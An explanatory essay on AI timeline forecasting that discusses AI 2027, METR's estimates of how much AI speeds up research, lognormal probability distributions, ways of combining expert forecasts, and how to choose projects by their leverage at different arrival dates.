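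*AI 2027* got a low grade on how much AI was speeding up AI research, mainly because its starting estimate was too high. A commenter replying for the AI Futures Project explained that when the scenario came out, METR had not yet published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI. Its authors now think AI was helping about as much in late 2025 as they had originally believed it was at the start of that year.

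In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's investigation of Anthropic also gives a central estimate of 1.9, but for the speed-up in overall progress, which depends on computing power as well as research. Separating out the research speed-up, as Cotra did, and crediting AI with 80% of it gives a comparable figure of about 2.4. The same calculation gives about 1.6 for METR's lower estimate of 1.4.

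By this rough calculation, one company was close to the schedule in *AI 2027* in October 2026. That favours Kokotajlo over Erdil, who expected research to be hard to automate. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the scenario will follow, since the two sides disagree most about what happens when AI takes over the remaining research tasks.

Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the scenario's rapid progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence would begin in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's original pace, this progress would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They moved that range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

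### What makes an indicator useful

An observation is most useful for choosing between the positions if it meets four conditions:

1. The sides give it different probabilities in advance.
2. People on both sides can agree on whether it has happened.
3. It comes early enough to affect a decision.
4. It measures work that people rely on, and not only test scores.

Many well-known predictions are too vague to test or lack early milestones. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define this prediction more precisely before it could be tested, and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. It also expresses a wish that the company had predicted some earlier milestones. Without them, nobody can learn much from such a prediction until the date itself, when it is too late to prepare.

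The table applies the conditions to four candidates.

| Candidate | Different predictions? | Measurable? | Early enough? | Measures work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on new benchmarks | Barely | Yes | Yes | No |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | Yes, between Kokotajlo and Erdil | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Speed-up of AI research | Yes, between Kokotajlo and Erdil | With difficulty | Yes | Yes |
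| AI doing routine office work unchecked | Yes, but mainly after 2029 | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |

Revenue is a good test of Erdil's position because he expects growth to slow soon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leading AI companies' combined revenue has a 60% chance of at least tripling in 2027 if the near-term view is right, and a 20% chance if the multi-decade view is right. Someone who starts at 50% on each view should move to 75% on the near-term view if revenue at least triples, and to 67% on the multi-decade view if it doesn't. Few other observations due within a year could shift her estimate that much in either direction.

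The speed-up of AI research is closer to what Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about, but it is much harder to measure. AI slowed programmers down in METR's early trial, whereas Anthropic's technical staff later estimated, at the median, that it doubled their coding speed. Outside investigators with access to several companies could produce better figures, but those figures would do little to test Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, since they expect AI's effects to be slow however fast the research goes.

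Routine office work is a better test of that claim. A ministry could let an AI book travel for 1,000 ordinary requests without supervision, then compare its serious mistakes with those of human staff. If the AI failed in 2028, that would be almost no evidence for either side, because both had said they wouldn't be surprised. If it succeeded, that would count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect such reliability to take much longer, though they could still answer that most organisations will be slow to hand over the work.

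The joint statement included a promise to develop measures together, but no joint set seems to have appeared since. Lifland and Kokotajlo listed what they would follow in 2026: the speed-up of AI research, revenue and company valuations, the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and harder benchmarks. In January the AI Futures Project had also invited readers to forecast benchmark scores, revenue, the speed-up and public opinion for the year. A record of such forecasts prevents people from deciding afterwards that they had expected whatever happened.

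One item on Lifland and Kokotajlo's list shows why people need to agree on how to interpret a measure. In their original model, progress at the pace of *AI 2027* means that by the end of 2026 AI can complete coding tasks of about three working weeks, with 80% success. In their newer model, the same pace means tasks of about a year. A result of two months would be ahead of schedule on the original model and far behind on the newer one.

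Narayanan and Kapoor plan to expand their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI systems that carry out tasks, into an early-warning system. It would show when AI had become capable enough to transform a field such as law. They think reaching such a threshold is necessary for large effects but may not be sufficient. Their main claim is therefore easiest to test once AI has crossed a threshold. If AI becomes capable of most legal work in 2027, people can count how many law firms have reorganised around it by 2030.

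## Why a forecast of several decades leaves room for arrival within a few years

A minister can ask her adviser exactly which event he is forecasting and still misread the forecast. If he tells her that transformative AI is "decades away", she might conclude that it won't arrive while she is in office, but whether that follows depends on what he means by "decades away".

### Three meanings of "decades away"

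A forecaster who says transformative AI is decades away may be giving his median. If that median is 20 years, he thinks arrival within 20 years is as likely as not, but he hasn't said how likely it is within the first five.

He may be giving an earliest possible date. The physicists who answered "not in our lifetimes" were making this kind of claim.

A forecaster who says "several decades" may instead be giving a planning period. A pensions office, for example, might assume that AI transforms work in 2050 because it needs a date and its projections end that year. That date depends on how long pensions last, so it isn't evidence about when AI will transform work. Narayanan and Kapoor's planning horizon is similar, and it doesn't rule out dramatic change sooner.

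Ruling out arrival within a few years requires a claim about the earliest possible date, and that claim needs a separate argument. Anyone making the claim would have to identify a necessary step with a known minimum duration. Sometimes the definition of the event includes such a step. For example, Erdil and Barnett's threshold requires growth above 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, so it cannot be met in six months.

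Such a step is much harder to find for a capability. Erdil's revenue calculation comes close, because it gives seven or eight years even if Nvidia's growth never slows. But growth rates can rise, and Erdil did not treat the calculation as a minimum. His median estimate put the automation of remote work about 20 years away, but he still gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten.

### How much probability falls in the early years

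A *lognormal* curve is a simple way to turn a median into a full probability distribution. It is an ordinary bell curve drawn on a scale where each equal step doubles the number of years, so that 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 are evenly spaced. It suits waiting times because they cannot be negative and because many causes of delay multiply the wait. If each advance takes twice as much work as expected, the whole wait may double.

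The curve needs two numbers. One is the median, and the other is the spread, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the wait. Take a median of 20 years and a spread of 1.08. One standard deviation then multiplies or divides the wait by about 2.9, so roughly two-thirds of the probability lies between 7 and 59 years. The chance of arrival within *t* years is

Φ(ln(*t* / median) / spread),

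where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

Five years is a quarter of the median, and the natural logarithm of a quarter is −1.386. Dividing by 1.08 gives −1.28. In a bell curve, 10% of the area lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, so the chance of arrival within five years is 10%. The same calculation for ten years gives −0.64, and a chance of 26%.

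These results depend on the spread. The table keeps the median at 20 years and changes only how sure the forecaster is.

| Spread | 80% interval | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 to 43 years | 1% | 12% |
| 1.08 | 5 to 80 years | 10% | 26% |
| 1.65 | 2 to 166 years | 20% | 34% |

To get the chance of arrival within five years down to 1%, the adviser has to be 80% sure that AI will arrive between 9 and 43 years from now. That is a lot of confidence, given that forecasters have moved their medians by years within a few months. The choice of curve matters less. If AI had the same chance of arriving every year, about 3.4%, the median would still be 20 years, and the chance of arrival within five would be 16%.

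Real forecasts with late medians differ in how likely they make early arrival. A lognormal that matches Erdil's two figures has a spread of about 1.3 and gives roughly a 15% chance within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave conditional dates of 2039 for a 25% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance, which imply a narrower spread of about 0.9 on the early side. Extending that curve backwards, and allowing for the 20% chance that the panel will not agree before 2100 that AGI exists, gives only about 3% by 2031. That figure is rough because nobody asked the panel about 2031.

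The lognormal with a median of 20 years and a spread of 1.08 peaks at about year 6. A forecaster could call year 6 the most likely time for AI to arrive and still see even odds of waiting more than 20 years. People who build a forecast as a story, by repeatedly asking what will most likely happen next, tend to end up near an early date like this one. Suppose progress needs four independent steps, each of which most likely takes six months but has a median of a year. The story would take two years, but the median for all four steps together is about five years, because a long delay in any one step delays the whole sequence. This gap between the most likely year and the median confused readers of *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note about it seven months after publishing the scenario.

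### What changes when nothing happens

Suppose five years pass without transformative AI, and the adviser learns nothing else in that time. He removes the 10% he had placed on those years, which leaves 90%. Half of 90% is 45%, so his new median is where the original curve reaches 55% (10% plus 45%). That is about year 23, three years later than his original median.

| Years without arrival | New median | Years left until the median | Chance in the next five years |
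|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 20 | 20 | 10% |
| 5 | Year 23 | 18 | 18% |
| 10 | Year 29 | 19 | 18% |
| 20 | Year 41 | 21 | 16% |

As the last column shows, if five years pass without transformative AI, the adviser should think arrival in the next five years more likely than he did at the start. His original curve had 16% between year 5 and year 10, and 16% out of the remaining 90% is 18%. An official who accepts this forecast would be mistaken to relax because the first five years passed without arrival.

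The adviser could also say "about 20 years away" in 2026, 2031, 2036 and 2046 without changing his mind about anything. Listeners would probably think he was making excuses. In practice, he would learn a great deal between those dates from AI's progress, and listeners should judge him on whether he adjusted his forecast in response.

### Kokotajlo's and Ord's distributions

In early 2026, Ord published his own distribution alongside Kokotajlo's in Forethought. The two distributions are for different events, so their shapes can be compared directly, but not their dates.

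| | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI could take over if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of progress |
| 10% chance | 2027, about 1 year away | About 3 years away |
| Median | 2030, about 4 years away | 2038, about 12 years away |
| 90% chance | After 2050, about 25 years away | About 100 years away |
| Early arrival | 27% by the peak in 2028 | About 20% within five years |

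Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% during later terms. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore the other 65%, including the 28% chance that AI arrives before that term begins.

Ord and Kokotajlo both put their 10% date about a quarter of the way to their median, as in the example with a median of 20 years and a spread of 1.08. Ord's distribution closely matches a lognormal with that spread up to the median. With a median of 12 years, the formula gives a 10% chance of arrival within three years and 21% within five, almost exactly his figures. Kokotajlo's distribution matches less well, since a lognormal with his median and the same spread would give a nearly 40% chance by the end of 2028.

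Ord's distribution has a much longer late tail than the lognormal. It reaches 90% after 100 years, while the lognormal with a spread of 1.08 reaches 90% after 48 years and leaves only a 2.5% chance of arrival more than a century away. Raising the spread to 1.65 would match Ord's late tail, but it would also raise the chance of arrival within five years to 30%, which is too high to match the early part of his distribution.

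One remedy is to set aside some probability that AI never arrives. If 9% goes to non-arrival and the other 91% follows a lognormal with a median of about 10.6 years and a spread of 1.03, the forecast matches all four of Ord's figures. Ord has not said that his long tail represents non-arrival. The correction hardly matters for planning over the next decade, but it matters a good deal to anyone deciding what to leave for the end of the century.

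Kokotajlo's distribution is already out of date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Kokotajlo, one of the co-authors, had earlier given a lower chance even for a date up to a year later. The group also expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of such an AI before 2029 at 50%. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Lifland's median forecast for it moved from about 2030 to 2027.

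The main cause was METR's report on Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its former rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive modelled distribution had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Either something unlikely happened, METR's estimate is too high, or the model's distributions were too narrow. The group looked for faults in the model but could not reach firm conclusions. A distribution for the date of arrival can therefore span decades and still be too narrow about the next few months.

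### Combining several forecasts

Suppose the minister has three advisers whose median forecasts for the same event are 5, 12 and 30 years, each with a spread of 1.08. The medians are invented to represent the near-term, decade-scale and multi-decade positions. She trusts the advisers equally and wants to combine their forecasts into a single distribution.

The simplest sound way to combine the three advisers' forecasts is to average their probabilities of arrival by each date, which gives a *mixture* of the three distributions. The advisers put the probability of arrival within five years at 50%, 21% and 5%, which average to 25%. Repeating this for every date gives a median of about 12 years and an 80% interval from a little over 2 years to about 66. Measured in doublings, the interval is wider than any single adviser's because it includes the disagreement between them as well as each one's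 own uncertainty.

If she averages their dates instead, she gets about 16 years. She can't work out the chance of arrival within five years from that average alone. If she draws a lognormal distribution around it with the same spread, the chance is 14%, a little over half the correct figure. It is too low because, in the average, a colleague's distant date offsets the view of the adviser who thinks there is an even chance of arrival within five years.

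Averaging dates can also mislead because the average can change a lot when the chance of early arrival barely changes. If the third adviser changes his median from 30 years to 90, the average rises from 16 years to 36. The chance of arrival within five years falls only from 25% to 24% in the mixture, because he had already put it at just 5%.

The combined forecast depends on how much the minister trusts each adviser, but less than one might expect. If she thinks the near-term adviser is probably wrong, and so gives that forecast a weight of only 10% and divides the rest equally between the other two, the chance of arrival within five years is still 17%, or about one in six.

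If five years pass without transformative AI, she should adjust the weight she gives each adviser as well as each adviser's curve. The near-term adviser had put the chance of arrival by then at 50%, so his weight falls from a third to 22%, while the multi-decade adviser's rises to 42%. The chance of arrival in the following five years is still about 25%. She now trusts the near-term adviser less, but the other two forecasts have risen. The decade-scale adviser gives a 28% chance for the next five years, up from 21% for the first five, and the multi-decade adviser gives 11%, up from 5%.

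Ord similarly suggests in Forethought that a mixture of forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable one to use. In 2023, each of them forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. The mixture has a clear meaning because all three were answering the same question. Mixing one adviser's date for an automated coder with another's date for 5% growth would not produce a forecast of either event.

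### Whether disagreement among experts calls for a wide distribution

Ord goes further and argues that lasting disagreement requires a wide distribution. Someone who is nearly certain of a narrow range of years must think that equally informed people who disagree are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly. But among equals, he says, the other person sees more clearly about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no one person is well placed to judge. Many of them have wide distributions themselves. In a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI summarised in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

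The reactions to METR's report support him. Lifland and colleagues concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Zvi, who thought most people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, put the chance somewhat below 50% and worried that some were now overreacting. Naam still thought that forecasts of this kind greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. All of them had followed the subject closely, and more evidence had not led them to agree.

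The spread of expert opinion may not be a good measure of how uncertain people should be, because experts can all be wrong in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it, as had Todd himself in March 2025. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were slightly too optimistic. METR's result also surprised many of the same people. Zvi reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

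The next shared error could be in the other direction. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small world, and mentions that two of the most prominent, Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married. Many of them changed their minds within days because of one report, whose most important evidence Anthropic had redacted. Lifland and colleagues supported their new dates with half a dozen methods, most of which gave dates in 2027. But nearly all the methods start from METR's estimate, from figures that Anthropic published or from people's own reports of how much AI helps them. If those inputs are too high, the methods that use them will give dates that are too early.

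Forecasters can share errors, so a view shouldn't be weighted by how many of them hold it. Suppose nine forecasters expect transformative AI in 2027 because they trust the same report, and a tenth, who doesn't, expects it in 2045. Giving each forecaster equal weight would put 90% on the early view. It is better to treat the nine as one view and weight it by how trustworthy the report is. All the experts may also be missing the same thing, in which case the true date could fall outside the whole range of their forecasts. The probability distribution should therefore be at least as wide as their disagreement.

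Deferring to other people can also hide a good argument. Ord's point about equals does not apply to someone who has noticed a fact the others overlooked. If she moves her forecast most of the way to the average before announcing it, nobody else learns that she had a reason to differ. The others may then treat her forecast as independent support for the average, although she based most of it on theirs.

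One commenter on Ord's essay keeps two forecasts. His public one gives full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. It is close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone, and he publishes it so that others do not count borrowed opinions twice. His private forecast takes other people's views into account, and it is a bit wider, with a later median. He notes that deferring also raises his probability of very early arrival, because some people he respects expect AI sooner than he does.

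Having two forecasts answers most of the objection. The undiluted forecast is more useful in an argument, where people need to know what each person has noticed. Decisions are more safely based on the diluted one, because a person who has found an argument that seems decisive may have missed the reply to it. Ord's claim is strongest as advice to people, such as most ministers, who must act without being able to judge the technical arguments themselves.

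### Weighting whole worldviews

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against blending their view with *AI 2027*. Their warning is the most serious challenge to combining forecasts because it concerns the causes behind the predicted dates.

In another invented example, one adviser thinks very capable AI will exist in 2 years and will transform the economy 2 years after that, because the AI itself will do most of the work of reorganising companies. A second thinks such AI will take 10 years and its effects another 30, because people will have to do the reorganising. If the minister averages each part, she gets capable AI in 6 years and a transformed economy 16 years later, in year 22. Neither adviser believes this, and it is hard to say what would cause it, since companies would have to reorganise more slowly than if AI did the work and faster than if people did.

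She can avoid this by weighting each view as a whole, without changing its parts. With equal weights, she would assign a 50% chance to transformation around year 4 and a 50% chance to transformation around year 40, though both dates are quite uncertain. A plan aimed at year 22 would be far too late in the first case and possibly obsolete in the second.

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. This is a reason to combine views by weighting them. If a worldview tends to be right or wrong as a whole, it is natural to express doubt about it as a probability that all of it is mistaken. Moving each of its estimates slightly towards the other side's would represent small errors, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider less likely.

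Some combinations of parts make sense, provided someone can explain how the parts would work together. Cowen expects the capability soon and the effects slowly, which combines the first half of one adviser's story with the second half of the other's. These views are consistent if he thinks the effects of even very capable AI will be delayed until laws, habits and organisations change. The minister should then add Cowen's view to the mixture as a third worldview with its own weight.

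Narayanan and Kapoor's view is harder to weight because they decline to give a probability distribution. They call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and say that human choices could still lead to very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. The minister therefore has to estimate a distribution for them, perhaps starting from their expectation that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. She should record that the estimate is her own reading, and check how much her conclusions change under other readings. Her choice will make little difference to the chance of transformation within five years, because any fair reading of their view puts that chance close to zero. Her combined estimate for those five years then depends almost entirely on how much weight she gives to the other views.

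## Choosing projects by when they pay off and how much they matter then

To decide whether to start her five-year doctorate, the student needs more than a probability distribution over arrival dates. She also has to consider how much good the doctorate would do if transformative AI arrived while she was still writing the thesis, a few years after she finished, or late in her career. A project's *leverage* in a given period is how much good it does if transformative AI arrives then. To value a project, she multiplies the chance of arrival in each period by the project's leverage in that period, then adds up the results.

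Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, says people should in theory follow this rule, and observes that the probabilities have received far more attention than the leverage. *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, a LessWrong post about choosing a career, sets up a similar sum because the wrong choice might leave a person with no impact.

### The discount for lead time

The simplest reason leverage differs between periods is lead time, which is how long a piece of work takes to become useful. For example, Ord writes in his Forethought essay that he hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book about the greatest risks to humanity, because he thought AGI might be too close. After it came out, he thought there wasn't time to write another. He now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

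Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for it to influence people. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no risk of AI arriving first.

The same calculation works for any lead time and any forecast. The table applies it to the forecasts of the minister's three invented advisers, which have medians of 5, 12 and 30 years, and shows how much of a project's value is left after the discount.

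| Lead time | Median 5 years | Median 12 years | Median 30 years | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 80% | 95% | 99% | 92% |
| 5 years | 50% | 79% | 95% | 75% |
| 10 years | 26% | 57% | 85% | 56% |

On the combined forecast, a project that takes ten years has to be about 1.8 times as good as one that works immediately (1 divided by 0.56) to be worth choosing, which may be less than many people expect. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if the best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for timelines.

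Slow projects can pay off well because some of them grow. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members. Ord also recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners.

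The discount is a first approximation, because it treats a project as worthless before a certain day and fully valuable afterwards. If AI arrives in year six, a book that took five years has had only one year to change anyone's mind, so 80% is slightly too high. But a doctoral student may publish something useful in her second year, so a five-year discount is too large for her. Estimating a project's leverage separately for each period deals with both problems.

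### A quick project and a slow one

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. The quick one is a set of emergency procedures for a government to follow if an AI company loses control of a model. The slow one is a training programme for future regulators. The numbers in this example are invented, and the units of leverage are arbitrary because only the comparison between the projects matters.

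| | Within 5 years | In 5 to 15 years | Later | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | |
| Leverage of the quick project | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.175 |
| Leverage of the slow project | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.425 |

The quick project's total is 0.20 × 3 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 1.175. The slow project contributes nothing if AI arrives within five years, but its total is higher, at 0.35 × 1.5 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.425, so the funder should choose it.

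The result is fairly sensitive to its inputs. The quick project would come out ahead if its leverage in the first period were above 4.25 instead of 3, or if the chance of arrival within five years were above about 26%, with the other two chances shrinking in proportion. Well-informed people change their estimates by that much. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt (2026) raised his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, and called his guesses unstable.

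Replacing the funder's probabilities with those of the minister's three advisers shows how much depends on the forecast.

| Forecast | Within 5 years | In 5 to 15 years | Later | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median 5 years | 50% | 35% | 15% | 1.92 | 0.83 |
| Median 12 years | 21% | 37% | 42% | 1.21 | 1.40 |
| Median 30 years | 5% | 21% | 74% | 0.73 | 1.80 |
| Combined | 25% | 31% | 44% | 1.29 | 1.34 |

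Two of the advisers would find the choice easy, but the projects are almost tied on the combined forecast. The funder would then gain little from refining the probabilities further, and more from checking whether the quick project's leverage in the first period is 3, or closer to 2 or 6.

### Why early arrival might offer more leverage

Greenblatt thinks most people working on AI risk should focus on scenarios in which transformative AI arrives early. *Timelines to what?*, a post in the newsletter Multiplier, condenses several of his arguments into two. The first is that few people are working on the problem now. If transformative AI arrives late, many more people, including world leaders, will have joined them, and existing work will have had longer to succeed, so each person who starts today would make less difference.

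Second, people can target their work more precisely when preparing for early arrival, because they probably know which companies and countries will build the AI, roughly how it will work, and which politicians will be in charge. Someone preparing for 2045 has to guess all of this.

Greenblatt also thinks that early arrival is riskier, and that most kinds of work do more good where the risk is higher. Whether the second point holds depends on how high the risk is. On a *logistic curve*, a common model, the effect of effort is proportional to the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure, so effort matters most when the two are equally likely. If an optimist gives humanity a 60% chance of handling AI well if it arrives early and 90% if it arrives late, her effort does about 2.7 times as much good in the early case (0.6 × 0.4 against 0.9 × 0.1). A pessimist who puts the same chances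 at 1% and 40% should draw the opposite conclusion, because his effort does about 24 times as much good in the late case.

Delaney calls one side of this "firefighting", which means focusing on the scenarios where the danger is greatest. It suits people who think disaster is fairly unlikely and would come mainly from unusually early arrival. Delaney calls the other side "playing to your outs", a term from card games, which means concentrating on scenarios where success is still possible. So two people could agree that early arrival is more dangerous but disagree about whether to focus on that scenario.

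### Why later arrival might offer more

In the Forethought research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that early arrival does not always offer more leverage. They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

Some of their reasons concern resources. If AI arrives later, people worried about it will have had time to save money, train researchers and learn from their mistakes. The note puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, at 10% to 25% a year. A footnote in the forum version, Forethought's *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, gives yearly growth of 10% to 20% for membership and about 24% for committed money, excluding money from the failed cryptocurrency company FTX. If the community's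 resources kept growing at 10% to 25% a year from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035, they would reach between two and six times their starting size. But growth may slow, and a community can lose its money or its sense of purpose.

MacAskill and Taylor's more original argument is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. People who compare timelines usually consider only the reduction in risk. MacAskill and Taylor estimated the value of that future by asking what else has to go right.

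| What has to go right (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Enough people with power have good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| People think their values through and manage to cooperate | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
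| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Each estimate assumes that everything in the rows above it has gone right, so multiplying the estimates gives the value of the future, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible.

The first row shows why 2035 comes out best. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining the power to dominate everyone else and, if it does, a 22% risk that a small group then seizes control. She gives China a 10% chance of dominating, with a 50% risk of such a seizure. Together these give about a 24% chance that a handful of people control nearly everything. By 2035 she thinks AI will develop less suddenly and the world will be better prepared, so the risk of a small group seizing control in a dominant United States falls to 10%. By 2045 that risk is lower still, but China is then more likely than the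 United States to dominate, which cancels out the gain.

Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates of how good the future will be in 2027 differ about fivefold, mostly because MacAskill thinks good enough values are much rarer. They agree much more closely on how the dates compare, which is what matters here. Preventing a takeover is worth 1.3 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 by Taylor's estimates, and 1.5 times as much by MacAskill's. Compared with 2045, preventing one in 2035 is worth 1.9 times as much by Taylor's published figures and 1.6 times as much by MacAskill's. However, Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which would lower her ratio to about 1.75.

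By these ratios, someone who thinks 2027 and 2035 are equally likely dates, and who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035, should concentrate on 2027 only if she could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points then. MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to do this. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a couple of years.

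MacAskill and Taylor reach a different conclusion about work meant to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing a coup by people who control AI. This work helps only if AI doesn't take over, and they think a takeover is less likely if AI arrives later. They therefore tentatively recommend that people doing this work concentrate on scenarios in which AI arrives more than ten years from now. Greenblatt is more sympathetic to this argument than to the others against his view, but he doubts that so much of the work should aim to improve the future in these other ways, or that such work does more good if AI arrives late.

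MacAskill and Taylor say their estimates are rough enough that, on another day, they might easily have found that 2027 came out best. They treat the exercise mainly as a demonstration that people should count the value of the future at all. It succeeds at that, but it isn't strong evidence for favoring 2035. For example, someone who could reduce the risk three times as much by working on early arrival should still do so, even if the future is worth 1.5 times as much when AI arrives later.

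The disagreement is narrower than the essays' titles suggest. Both sides would advise an experienced safety researcher to focus on scenarios where transformative AI arrives early, but they give different advice to a funder or to someone trying to prevent a coup.

### Which kinds of work should come first

Leverage also depends on the kind of work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord identified one reason to wait and four reasons to start early. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or another disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

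The reason to wait is *nearsightedness*, meaning that people understand distant problems poorly. A researcher may spend a decade making one kind of AI safer, only to find that a different kind matters. Ord thought research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

The first reason to start early is *course setting*. If a community is training the wrong kind of specialist, it is better to find out before it has trained hundreds. *Self-improvement*, such as getting a degree, is also useful for longer if it comes earlier. *Growth* means doing work now that leads to more work later. Ord thought an hour of recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of later work. *Serial depth* is the need to do some things in sequence, as builders must finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next. He was least sure about this reason because, in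 examples from business, a couple of years' head start usually seemed to be enough.

Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on setting the right course and building up resources, and leave most direct research until afterwards. The median expert in a survey he cited expected roughly human-level AI by 2040. Ord's decade ended in 2024, and forecasts have since moved earlier, so the same reasoning now supports much more direct research. Course setting, self-improvement and growth still matter, but they need enough time to pay off.

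In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) turned considerations like these into two simple models. He compared work on AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work on AI arriving in the 50 years after that ("later").

The first model covers the direct value of research. Nobody knows how hard AI safety is, so Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of total effort adds about the same chance of success. One more year of work then does a tenth as much good if other people are going to do ten times as much work anyway. The value of work on early arrival, relative to work on late arrival, is

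The value of extra work aimed at early arrival, relative to extra work aimed at late arrival, can be estimated as (chance of early arrival ÷ chance of late arrival) × (relevance of early work ÷ relevance of late work) × (total effort if late ÷ total effort if early). A result above 1 favors work aimed at early arrival.

Relevance measures how well people can aim their work, given that they see the near future more clearly than the distant future. Cotton-Barratt asked his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the factors, and the median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on later arrival, even though early arrival was much less likely.

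The second model assumes that work on a problem attracts more work, so adding 1% to the total done so far keeps the total 1% higher for good. The comparison then depends only on the probabilities and the amount of past work. Three times as much past work had gone into late arrival, so the same effort would add three times as large a percentage to the work on early arrival. The ratio of early to late value is therefore 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable.

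Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. He took the results as weak support for doing more work on early arrival, and as firmer evidence that neither kind of work was thousands of times better than the other. The inputs were so uncertain that the ratio in the first model ranges from about 0.1, using all the lowest estimates, to about 150, using all the highest.

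His "soon" period ends in 2035. Ord's current distribution gives transformative AI about a 40% chance of arriving by then, so the ratio of early to late probability is about 0.7 instead of 0.22. If nothing else had changed, the first model would now give about 10 and the second about 2, and both would favour early arrival. But far more people work on AI safety than in 2015, and the same researchers might now give quite different estimates of how much effort each problem will receive.

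### A degree or a job

*Timelines to what?* applies the idea of leverage to someone choosing between a job in government policy and a master's degree. The degree would take up 2027 and 2028, make her 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036, and have no effect after that.

If she assumes that AI will arrive on the median date, the end of 2033, the two options tie. She could work for seven years without the degree, or for five years with it at 1.4 times the effect, which is equivalent to seven years without it.

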